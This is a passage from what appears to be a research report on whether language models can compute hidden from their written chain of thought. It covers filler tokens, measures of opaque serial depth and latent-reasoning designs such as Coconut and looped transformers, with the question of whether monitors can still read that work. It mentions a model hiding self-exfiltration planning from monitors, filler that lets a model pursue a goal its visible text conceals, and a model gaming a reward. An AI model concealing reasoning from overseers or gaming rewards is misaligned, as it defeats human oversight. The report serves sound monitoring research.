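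Four numbers form six pairs, and six dots can add one pair each in a single layer. In the next layer, each dot checks whether adding a third number brings both digits of its sum to zero. The dot for C and D holds 35, and adding B does this. The answer position then checks whether any dot found a match. A list of 12 numbers has 66 pairs, so this method needs 66 dots, but still only three rounds of attention because the dots work in parallel.

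Filler helps much less when the steps of a computation must happen in sequence. For example, a model might be given a list of instructions for rearranging five cups in a row and asked for the final order. It can combine the first and second instructions into one while combining the third and fourth, and then combine the results in pairs until one instruction is left. Eight instructions take three rounds of this, and 1,000 take ten. The model can spread the work within a round across filler dots, but each round depends on the results of the previous one.

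The number of layers limits the number of rounds, because a result from one layer can feed only into higher layers, at the same position or a later one. This method will therefore fail on a long enough list, however many dots the prompt contains. If the model instead writes down the order of the cups after each instruction, each written result becomes input to the first layer, and the model can continue through the list.

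In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved a general version of this limit for an idealised transformer with a fixed number of layers. If the amount of filler can grow as a fixed power of the input length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit can solve these problems in a fixed number of stages, however long the input, by doing many operations in parallel at each stage. Theorists believe, but have not proved, that the cup problem is outside this class.

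In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) proved that some problems require more layers in transformers with low-precision arithmetic, and that filler in the form of pause tokens can't replace those layers. They also trained a two-layer transformer to tell whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s. It learned the task with pause tokens but apparently couldn't without them.

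These results concern inputs of growing length, so they don't rule out a benefit on short chains of dependent steps. A model may have enough layers for three lookups but fail to complete them reliably at a single position. Extra positions could then improve its chances of completing them without adding depth.

### From no effect to a measurable gain

Early tests on commercial models found no benefit from filler text. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced chains of thought with dots and saw no improvement over answering immediately. Pfau and colleagues reported that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did equally well on common tests with and without filler.

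Pfau and colleagues wanted to know whether transformers were incapable of using filler or had never learned to. They trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters on ten million 3SUM puzzles. On lists of 12 numbers, it reached 100% accuracy with filler dots, but without them it reached 66%, which was close to guessing. On lists of six, it could learn the puzzle with or without the dots.

The model needed special training to get this benefit. Half of its training examples had the sums of the pairs in place of the dots, which showed it a method it could carry out in parallel. When trained on dots alone, it scored about 71% on lists of 14, no better than without filler. It also failed to use the dots in eight of nine runs after training on more natural chains of thought, in which later steps depended on earlier ones. Pfau and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time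 were unlikely to benefit from filler, but that nothing in the architecture prevented it.

Larger models benefited without any such training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (December 2025), Greenblatt reported results on 907 fairly easy competition mathematics problems. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them when it had to answer immediately and 51% when the prompt included the numbers 1 to 300 after the problem. Rows of dots and 300 words of "lorem ipsum", a printer's dummy text, worked about as well. On generated arithmetic problems, adding the numbers 1 to 100 raised the model's score from 46.8% to 58.7%.

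Written reasoning helped far more than filler. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems with 12,000 reasoning tokens. Filler raised the scores of Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro on these problems by seven points each, but some models gained nothing, including GPT-5.1, which scored 20.9% without filler and 20.4% with it. On arithmetic, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 53.2% to 31.8% with filler. The filler may have lowered its score by making it start reasoning in writing, since Greenblatt counted such responses as wrong in the related test of chained facts.

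Repeating the problem several times raised Opus 4.5's score by about as much as filler did, but repetition can also help by letting the early words of a question draw on the later ones, which is possible only from the second copy onward. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested repetition on seven models in February and March 2025. It improved accuracy significantly in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and never significantly reduced it. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help.

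The full stops came with an instruction to ignore them, which may have made them less useful. Still, the comparison shows that a gain from repetition isn't evidence of computation over meaningless text. In Greenblatt's experiments, Qwen3-235B improved from 31.6% to 35.8% with repetition but showed no significant gain from filler. Opus 4.5 seems to have improved from the extra positions alone.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested a wider range of models. They used three tasks: multiplying four-digit numbers, evaluating nested arithmetic expressions, and counting the variables in a piece of code. Across 13 models and 17 kinds of filler, they found gains of up to 13 percentage points. Most of the models already did so well at counting variables that filler had little room to help. The other two tasks gave mixed results,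 as this selection shows for counting from 1 to 100:

| Model | Nested arithmetic, without and with filler | Multiplication, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
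| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |

The largest gain in the study, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is not reliable. The researchers couldn't stop that model from reasoning in writing, which it did in about 90% of its responses. They discarded those responses, and the remaining ones were probably for easier problems.

### Does filler only change how a model reads the prompt?

A model's accuracy can depend on small details of wording. One commenter on Greenblatt's post suggested that the filler might simply make the prompt look like a situation that calls for a correct answer. Greenblatt's instructions made this more plausible, since they told the model that the filler would give it "extra space to process the problem". Greenblatt then varied the instructions for Opus 4.5:

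| Prompt | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No filler and no mention of it | 45.2% |
| Filler, described as extra space | 51.1% |
| Filler with no explanation | 50.4% |
| Filler, described as a distraction | 51.1% |
| A promise of filler, but no filler | 45.8% |

The score depended on whether the filler was there and hardly at all on how the instructions described it. This rules out the wording as the cause, but the numbers in the filler could still act as a cue.

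Moving the filler is a better test of whether it acts only as a general cue to try harder. Such a cue should work before or after the question, but the model can work on the question only after reading it. Baherwani and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the repeated word "pause" as filler. Placing it after the question raised multiplication accuracy from 71.8% to 80.7%. Placing it before the question gave 73.4% on multiplication and slightly lowered the score on arithmetic. For this model, the results favour computation over a change in how it reads the prompt.

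The objection is partly right about other models. Filler clearly changed the general behaviour of Qwen3.5-397B. The model got 90.6% of multiplications right without filler but almost none after a list of animal names, because it switched from short answers to long outputs.

Baherwani and colleagues also tested Qwen3-235B with the filler blocked from using any earlier text, including the question. Without worked examples in the prompt, counting had raised the model's multiplication score from 57.3% to 60.9%, and with the block the score was still 60.7%. The model could not have been using the filler to work on the question, so this small gain must have come from something else, such as a change in how the model spread its attention.

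An improvement in accuracy is therefore not enough to show hidden computation. Stronger evidence has to come from the activations.

### Finding the intermediate results

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) looked for this evidence in two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They chose tasks with intermediate results they could name, such as adding the atomic numbers of two elements. Filler raised Kimi K2's score on that task from 27% to 36%, and DeepSeek V3's from 21% to 24%.

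The largest gain was on short chains of equations, where the model had to calculate each result from numbers in the prompt. For example, if one variable is 50 and a second is twice the first minus 21, the model might have to find twice the second minus 29. The second variable is 79, so the answer is 129. DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of these problems without filler and 61% with it.

Attention patterns showed how the dots could have contributed. When DeepSeek V3 answered a question without filler, up to 15.8% of the attention at the answer position went to the question. With filler, this fell to 3–4% at the same layer, while 13–18% went to the dots. The dots also attended to the question, so information was passing from the question to the dots and from the dots to the answer.

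The researchers then converted the activations at each dot and layer into predicted tokens. For sums of two atomic numbers, the first number was easiest to read at the early dots and the second at later ones. Their sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers were usually still present but the sum was missing, so the model had apparently recalled both numbers and failed to add them.

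On the equations, DeepSeek V3 showed the same limit on depth as in the theory. Without filler, the intermediate results appeared in order from lower to higher layers at the answer position. With filler, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each result appeared just before the model wrote the token for it. The dots seem to have let the model spread its usual single-pass calculation over more positions without making it step-by-step.

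Finding a number in the activations does not prove that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Brauer and colleagues copied the stored values for the dots from one question to another. One question might ask for Mozart's age at death plus 93 (128), and the other for the atomic number of iridium plus 93 (170). The researchers kept the words of the Mozart question but replaced the values stored for its dots with those from the iridium question.

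Across 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th in DeepSeek V3's ranking of possible next tokens. In 13% of cases, it became the model's answer. For the equations, the transplant changed 34.7% of answers, but only 6.4% became the other question's answer. Complete swaps may be uncommon because the model can still read the original question directly.

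The effect also depended on which dots the researchers replaced. In sums of two atomic numbers, they could read the first number at 12 of the 53 filler positions. Transplanting only those 12 raised the ranking 93% as much as transplanting all 53, while transplanting the other 41 had little effect. If filler worked only as a general cue, swapping it between two questions in the same format should not push the model towards one particular wrong answer. These results are strong evidence that DeepSeek V3 stored question-specific results at the dots and used them.

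A model can also write the filler itself. Brauer and colleagues instructed Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, not to reason in words and showed it examples containing filler. It wrote filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with counting.

### Reading what the text leaves out

A model can therefore do useful computation while writing meaningless text. The intermediate results may still be readable from its activations, and Brauer and colleagues tested whether someone who did not already know those results could recover them.

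Their method converts the activations at every dot into predicted tokens, using the upper half of the layers. It subtracts the average prediction across all questions to remove tokens that appear regardless of the question, then lists the 50 tokens with the highest total scores. Another language model uses this list to guess what the first model was working on. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as this second model, the method recovered the intermediate results for 82% to 94% of correctly answered questions, depending on the task and model. Taking the top two tokens of the right type from the list recovered them for 35% to 85%.

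Sonnet got some of its correct answers by inference. For sums of two atomic numbers in DeepSeek V3, Sonnet identified both numbers 82.3% of the time. When the researchers replaced the correct numbers in the list with random ones, Sonnet still identified both 39.2% of the time, presumably by working them out from element names elsewhere in the list. Those names also came from the activations, so the method was still recovering real information from DeepSeek V3.

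These conditions were favourable because every intermediate result was a number or a name, and nobody had trained the models to make their activations hard to read. A plan or an intention might not correspond to any single word, and the method can't detect computation that doesn't show up in the predicted tokens.

There is less evidence that models can learn to make much greater use of filler. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning, and it began to use certain kinds of filler more often but showed no lasting advantage over answering without filler. When they rewarded it for solving a second problem while it appeared to reason about a first, it earned the reward in other ways instead of hiding work in the text. In a separate test, they found that filler can help a model pursue an instructed goal that its visible text does not reveal.

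Outside researchers can read activations only in open-weight models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They can measure how filler text affects Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro, but only Anthropic and Google can check what those models compute while processing the filler.

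## How deep can computation run between one readable token and the next?

Filler text can't extend a chain of dependent steps beyond what a transformer's layers allow. To go further, an ordinary model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. Korbak and colleagues base much of their case for monitoring on this limit, and two groups have since tried to measure it.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

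If a 60-layer model first computes a result in layer 50, only the ten layers above can use it directly, whether at that token or a later one. Any reasoning that builds on the result and needs more than ten layers must therefore pass through the text.

Korbak and colleagues add that models trained on human text tend to use words with their ordinary meanings. So for hard enough tasks, a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and people can normally understand what it writes there. They call this the externalized reasoning property in their position paper.

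The network's design makes working memory necessary, but the text's readability is only a tendency that further training could weaken. Some of the information the model uses must appear in the text, but this could be the harmless part, with the incriminating part worked out between tokens. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require long reasoning. They think it likely for harms that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as a model secretly copying itself to another computer, but not for every dangerous action.

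Models also write out reasoning that they could have done silently. This helps monitors too, but a model could stop doing it without losing any ability. The architecture forces a model to write out its reasoning only when a task needs deeper computation than the model can run between tokens, so it matters where that limit lies.

### What complexity theory proves

Complexity theorists study such limits by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple operations. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output. Brown-Cohen and colleagues summarise a series of proofs that shallow circuits can reproduce any transformer with a fixed number of layers. Depending on the assumptions, their depth either stays constant as the input grows or increases only with the logarithm of the input's length. The transformer therefore can't solve a problem that needs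 deeper circuits unless it writes intermediate steps.

Following a long list of instructions for rearranging cups is probably one such problem. Another is planning in a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choosing a series of actions whose results are partly random. If some widely believed conjectures are true, no circuit of logarithmic depth can solve this planning problem in general. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single pass.

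These arguments depend on unproven conjectures about circuit depth. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how long certain search problems take. The refutation doesn't directly affect the circuit-depth conjectures, but it is a reason not to treat them as settled.

One result needs no conjecture. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) considered the task of applying L functions in sequence, where each result is the input to the next. They proved that a transformer with L layers fails at this task whenever

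H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where H is the number of attention heads in each layer, d is how many numbers each head works with, p is the number of bits per number, and n is the length of the prompt. The left side measures how much information attention can bring to one position. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, worked out when this guarantee of failure would apply to real models. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the left side is 28 × 128 × 16 = 57,344. The right side reaches that value only when the prompt length is a number with more than 10³⁴ digits.

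The theorem therefore doesn't rule out anything for any prompt that could exist. Theory gives good reason to think that every transformer has a limit, but it doesn't establish what that limit is for a particular model.

### A test on ordinary benchmarks

Kurtulush wanted to know whether the limit affects models at ordinary prompt lengths. If it does, written reasoning should help most on problems with many dependent steps. Kurtulush publicly registered this prediction before collecting most of the data, along with a prediction that reasoning would be useless or harmful on problems with few such steps.

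The experiment used three models that had not been trained to reason at length, and up to 800 questions from each of five benchmarks. In one condition, the models had to answer directly, usually within 32 tokens. The limit was 64 tokens for the harder mathematics set and 256 for programs. In the other condition, the models could reason for up to 2,048 tokens. The table shows accuracy without and with written reasoning:

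| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 23.1% → 91.1% | 13.8% → 73.6% | 39.9% → 93.8% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 16.8% → 84.3% | 4.7% → 63.3% | 31.9% → 87.3% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 74.4% → 45.7% | 51.8% → 61.0% | 62.2% → 85.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.1% → 78.7% | 68.8% → 71.3% | 82.0% → 84.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.5% → 90.5% | 82.2% → 85.5% | 94.5% → 95.2% |

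Written reasoning added 54 to 68 percentage points in mathematics but at most 4.6 on MMLU and ARC, which mostly test knowledge. Contrary to part of the prediction, it didn't significantly harm performance on those two.

The contrast between mathematics and knowledge questions is weaker evidence than it looks because the models already scored so well on ARC that reasoning could add little, and they had probably seen many of the MMLU and ARC questions in training. Comparisons within a benchmark avoid some of these problems. Kurtulush estimated the number of dependent steps in each MATH problem by counting equations. Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B solved 45.5% of one-step problems and 15.4% of those with seven or more steps. With reasoning, it solved 88.3% and 82.7%. The pattern was the same on GSM8K.

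Memorised answers don't explain the gains in mathematics. When Kurtulush switched to GSM-Symbolic, a version of GSM8K with different names and numbers, written reasoning still added 60 to 65 points.

But a model that writes more also does more computation in total, and Kurtulush acknowledges that the experiment can't separate this from the benefit of writing down intermediate results. The filler experiments help a little to separate the two. For Claude Opus 4.5, extra positions alone brought only a small part of the gain from written reasoning, although the written reasoning could use far more tokens.

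The programming results fit the prediction less well. Qwen2.5-7B did much worse when it reasoned before writing a program, and Kurtulush has no explanation for this. The direct answers also weren't entirely free of visible reasoning, since a program can partly serve as its own chain of thought.

Overall, the mathematics results support the idea that models need text for long chains of dependent steps. But they come from three older models, so they give little evidence of how many steps a current model can take in one pass.

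### Google DeepMind's definition

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind measure the architecture instead of the model's performance. They treat everything a model does between prompt and answer as one large circuit. Each gate carries out a simple operation, such as adding two numbers, taking the larger of two, or applying a function to a single number. They mark the points that a person can read, which in an ordinary language model are the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit that doesn't pass through a readable point.

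Many circuits can compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest one:

depth = minimum over circuits C of (maximum over paths P in C of the length of P).

The number of gates may grow no faster than a fixed power of the model's parameter count. Otherwise, a table listing the correct output for every possible input would make even a very long computation look shallow.

Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a real model. But any circuit that computes the same function as the model gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, so researchers can break the model into simple operations and count them along the longest path. Most of this depth comes from adding up long lists of numbers. Adding eight numbers in pairs takes three rounds, because they become four sums, then two, then one. In general, adding n numbers this way takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up.

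A tiny network might have one input, two layers of four units, and one output. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a function, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights, adds the results in two rounds and applies a function, which takes four steps. The output takes one step of multiplication and two of addition, so the depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

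Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation by hand for Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models:

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but is only 2.6 times as deep. Many of the extra parameters come from wider layers, which do more work in parallel.

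The hand calculations take hours, so the researchers also wrote a program that reads a model's code and produces a bound in seconds. Its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than the hand-calculated ones because it misses some ways of combining operations. The program gave a bound of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters out of 91 billion, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses all its parameters for every token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower.

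That comparison exaggerates the effect of the experts, because the mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers, while Gemma 3 12B had 48. With 28 layers, Gemma's depth would be about 6,600 if it shrank in proportion, so the number of layers accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gap. The researchers also used a much shorter context for the mixture-of-experts model, but this matters little, since by the hand formula, shortening Gemma 3 12B's context from 128,000 tokens to 512 removes only 128 steps. Other design differences could explain the rest. Using experts lets a developer add parameters without adding layers, but a mixture-of-experts model with as many layers as an ordinary one might be about as deep.

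### Which points count as readable

The definition leaves people to decide which points are readable, and this choice can affect the depth more than all the arithmetic. For example, some experimental models feed a weighted blend of several candidate tokens back into the network at each step instead of picking a single token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count the blend as readable because it consists of ordinary tokens. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research would not, because the human text the model learned from contained no such blends. For a model that takes 1,000 of these steps, the two judgements give depths that differ by a factor of about 1,000.

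Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether proposed readable points in a computation are actually readable. One is to test whether someone can answer questions about the computation by looking only at those points. The other is to consider how training shaped them, since text that imitates human writing is more likely to be understandable.

Sheffield and colleagues turn the second idea into a rule that developers can apply before training starts. A model's outputs count as readable only if the model first learned to imitate material that people understand, such as text, code or images. The outputs must also come from that original vocabulary, which excludes activations and newly invented tokens. Finally, developers must not have changed the model so that it treats its tokens as another kind of data.

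The last condition excludes English text that merely encodes a model's activations. A developer could translate the activations into long passages of English after every step and then translate the passages back. If the passages were long enough to preserve nearly everything, they would be a code for the activations, whatever the sentences seemed to mean. The rule also excludes tokens that training adjusts by backpropagation, which traces errors backwards through a network to find small improvements. It allows ordinary reinforcement learning, because that only makes some written tokens more or less likely.

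The resulting measure is called NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. Its gates can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit can have up to 10²⁶ of them. For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximation:

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the width (how many numbers represent each token inside the network), S is the length of the context in tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The first term comes from four sums over lists about as long as the width or a few times longer. The second comes from attention, which adds up information from all the earlier tokens. The 17 covers the remaining operations.

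Suppose the 60-layer model from the start of the report has a width of 8,192, which is 2¹³, and a context of 131,072 tokens, which is 2¹⁷. Then

4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps per layer, and 60 × 86 = 5,160 steps in all.

Doubling the number of layers would add 5,160 steps, while doubling the width would add 240 and doubling the context would add only 60. This is why NLS depth closely follows layer count in most open-weight models.

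Depth figures are meaningful only when compared with others calculated in the same way. Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, less than half of Google DeepMind's 4,490. Sheffield's group uses gates that can do more at once, for example by handling two 16-bit numbers together or merging several operations into one, and lets some normalisation run alongside other work.

### Loops and latent steps

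In an ordinary model, writing more doesn't increase NLS depth, because the count starts again at each readable token. The example model has a depth of 5,160 whether it writes ten tokens or 10,000. The depth also stays the same if the model summarises its context, keeps written notes or exchanges messages in text with other models.

The computation between readable tokens gets deeper if the model runs its layers repeatedly before writing a token, or if it feeds its activations back into its first layer in place of a word. The second design is a form of latent reasoning.

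| Version of the example model | Calculation | NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 60 × 86 | 5,160 |
| Every layer runs twice per token | 2 × 5,160 | 10,320 |
| 1,000 latent steps in a row | 1,000 × 5,160 | 5,160,000 |

Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight text-reasoning model with an NLS depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. The version with two loops is well within this range, but the version with 1,000 latent steps is about 300 times deeper than the deepest open-weight model. Four latent steps would already give a depth of 20,640.

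Scaling up ordinary transformers would take a long time to produce such depths. In open-weight models, NLS depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If the number of active parameters grows with the square root of training compute, and training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, depth will grow by a factor of

5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22

per year and double every three to four years. Running every layer twice therefore adds as much depth at once as three or four years of ordinary scaling.

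If a model has long-term memory that stores activations after one conversation and loads them in the next, each conversation can build on earlier computation that never appeared as readable text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the number of layers, width and context length then no longer limit the depth of this computation.

### Where the measure misleads

Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that NLS depth overrates DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In each of its 61 layers, the model twice runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales a set of 16 numbers. Each run adds 100 steps to the longest path, or 12,200 in total. Without them, the path would be 25% shorter. The procedure uses no learned parameters, so it could hardly do any hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that a better measure might give less weight to paths with very little arithmetic.

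Kimi K3 is a less clear case. Some of its layers pass a running summary from each token to the next, which could in principle create a chain of computation as long as the text. But for this kind of summary, a mathematically equivalent calculation performs most of the steps in parallel, so the depth increases only moderately. Sheffield and colleagues consider the extra depth a real but limited concern, probably smaller than if the developers had reached the same depth by adding layers.

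The formula can also greatly underestimate depth if a looped model shares stored activations between its loops. Normally, each layer reads only what the same layer stored for earlier tokens, so results never reach lower layers. With a shared cache, the first loop at a new token can read what the last loop stored at the previous token. In the two-loop example, each new token could then add roughly another pass through the 60 layers, and 1,000 tokens could bring the depth into the millions. The definition of NLS depth counts this path, but someone who knew only the number of layers and loops would calculate 10,320.

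Depth also doesn't measure how much computation happens in parallel. If many models with high NLS depth switched from exchanging text to exchanging activations, the longest path might hardly change, but overseers could no longer read what the models sent one another. Sheffield and colleagues therefore propose also measuring the total arithmetic in any group of models connected without readable text.

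NLS depth doesn't depend on whether people can understand the text, so it would stay the same if reinforcement learning gradually turned a model's chain of thought into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues defined it this way because no one can know before training how readable the text will remain. They also worry that if a low score required readable text, developers would train models to write reasoning that looks clean, which might make the reasoning less honest.

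Researchers can separately test whether a model relies on hidden meanings by rewording its reasoning and checking whether its performance drops. A drop is hard to interpret because unfamiliar wording can also confuse a model that doesn't rely on hidden meanings. Even readable text may not explain much. Some models produce a whole passage at once and revise it in stages, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a draft that changes from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7" with no explanation in either version.

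The most important limitation is that depth gives only an upper bound on the computation a model does between tokens. Two models with the same architecture have the same NLS depth even if one has learned to use its layers far better. For example, researchers have trained models to do several reasoning steps in a single pass instead of writing them out, which leaves the depth unchanged. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, although Astra can solve much harder problems without writing out its reasoning. Tests of no-CoT capability can detect such differences, but only after a developer has trained the model.

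## How do models reason in activations instead of words?

An ordinary transformer can pass a result from its top layer back to its bottom layer only by writing a token. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that a token carries little information. Their test model holds 1,536 numbers at each position in its top layer, but a token from its vocabulary of 100,352 conveys less than 17 bits.

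Researchers have built several kinds of models that do more of their reasoning without words. These models differ in what they feed back into the bottom layer, and so in what an outsider can still learn by counting tokens or steps.

### Coconut: activations in place of words

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced Coconut, short for "Chain of Continuous Thought", in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. A Coconut model reads the question and then stops choosing tokens for a fixed number of steps. At each step, it feeds the activations from its top layer into its bottom layer at the next position, where the numbers for a word would normally go. Hao and colleagues call each of these steps a continuous thought. After the last one, the model writes its answer in ordinary text.

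The model learns this in stages. It first trains on solutions written out in words. The researchers then replace the first written step with one or two continuous thoughts, then do the same with the second step, and so on until no written reasoning remains. With two thoughts per step, a three-step solution ends up as six thoughts followed by the answer. Training scores only the remaining text, so the thoughts have to help the model predict that text but don't have to encode the deleted words.

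Hao and colleagues tested the method mainly on GPT-2:

| Method | GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | ProsQA (logic puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Pause tokens, trained in the same stages | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |

On GSM8K, Coconut was twice as accurate as answering immediately but much less accurate than written reasoning. It took 0.09 seconds per problem, compared with 0.26 for written reasoning. On ProsQA, which asks which of two made-up categories something belongs to, Coconut did much better than written reasoning. Hao and colleagues suggest that a continuous thought can hold several possible next steps at once, which lets the model search them in parallel. But pause tokens did almost as well on ProsQA, and they carry no results back to the bottom layer, so most of the gain there probably came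 from the staged training.

The gains were smaller on larger models. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 26.0% with immediate answers to 31.7% with one thought per step for Llama 3.2-3B, and from 42.2% to 43.6% for Llama 3-8B. Hao and colleagues think the switch from words to activations may be harder for larger models because they have had much more training on language.

Coconut's output contains no visible reasoning steps, but its forward passes are still easy to count because each continuous thought takes one. Hao and colleagues report an average of 8.2 tokens per GSM8K problem, made up of six thoughts and about two answer tokens. A provider could bill by the number of thoughts, but neither the customer nor an auditor would have any text to check the bill against.

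### The same request at 4 loops and at 32

A looped transformer does its extra work before each token instead of between tokens. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built one called Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters. It has only eight layers. The first two (P) convert the text into activations, the next four (R) run repeatedly, and the last two (C) turn the result into a prediction:

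e = P(text), s₀ = random numbers, sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), prediction = C(sᵣ).

Here r is the number of loops and sᵢ is the state after loop i. Each loop receives the previous state and the original input e, so the question remains available at every loop. Each token passes through 2 + 4r + 2 layers.

Huginn has about 1.5 billion parameters in its first and last layers, 1.5 billion in a repeated block, and 0.5 billion that represent the vocabulary. If we count the repeated block once per loop, each token uses about 2 + 1.5r billion parameters, where r is the number of loops.

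| | 4 loops | 32 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the user sees | 100 | 100 |
| Layers in sequence, per token | 20 | 132 |
| Weights used per token, counting repeats | 8 billion | 50 billion |
| Arithmetic for the whole answer | 1.6 × 10¹² operations | 1.0 × 10¹³ operations |
| Accuracy on ARC-Easy (school science) | 57.2% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (exam questions) | 23.3% | 31.4% |
| Accuracy on WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 55.2% | 59.4% |

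The two answers might differ in wording, but a reader couldn't tell from their length that one took six times as much arithmetic. Applying the usual formula to the model's 3.5 billion parameters gives 7 × 10¹¹ operations, which is less than half the true figure at 4 loops and 7% of it at 32.

The extra computation helps, though how much depends on the task. At 4 loops, Huginn does no better on MMLU than guessing, which scores 25%. The reported gain on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, is much larger, from 36.1% to 65.2%. But a chart by Geiping and colleagues shows the HellaSwag score near its peak at 8 loops, while their results table lists 45.1% for 8 loops, so the scores for different loop counts may not use the same scoring method.

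Geiping and colleagues also trained a matching model without loops on the same data, which allows a better comparison. After 180 billion training tokens, the model without loops solved 2.2% of GSM8K problems and the looped model solved 10.2%. After 800 billion tokens, the looped model solved 42.1% with 32 loops and none with a single loop. The models also wrote out their steps in these tests, so the loops supplemented written reasoning.

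Huginn uses computation inefficiently. With as much computation as a 50-billion-parameter model, it performed about as well as the first OLMo-7B, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, though OLMo-7B had trained on three times as much text. Repeating layers also brings diminishing returns. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) repeated a four-layer model up to 12 times and found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of the effective depth, so each doubling of depth added about the same number of points.

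### When the number of loops varies

Geiping and colleagues also had Huginn stop looping when two successive predictions were nearly identical, which barely affected its score in a test of conversation. With this rule, it used an average of 3.5 more loops per token on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics.

The Ouro models learn when to stop during training. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, gave them an exit gate, a small component that estimates after each loop the probability λ that the model should stop there. The model stops once the combined probability of having stopped reaches a chosen threshold:

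1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ) ≥ threshold.

If the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 after the first three loops, the combined probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.84. The model stops after two loops if the threshold is 0.5 and after three if it is 0.8. An operator could change the computation behind every answer by adjusting this one number, without changing the token count.

Ouro has much stronger results than Huginn. Zhu and colleagues trained versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens, and with four loops these matched ordinary models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. Looping saves memory but not arithmetic. Using 2.6 billion weights four times takes about as much arithmetic as running a 10-billion-parameter model once, which is more than the 8-billion-parameter model needs.

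### Abstract chain of thought: tokens without meanings

Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, kept the ordinary architecture and added 64 new tokens to the vocabulary, with labels such as C, AE and BB. They trained models to write a sequence of up to 128 of these tokens before answering.

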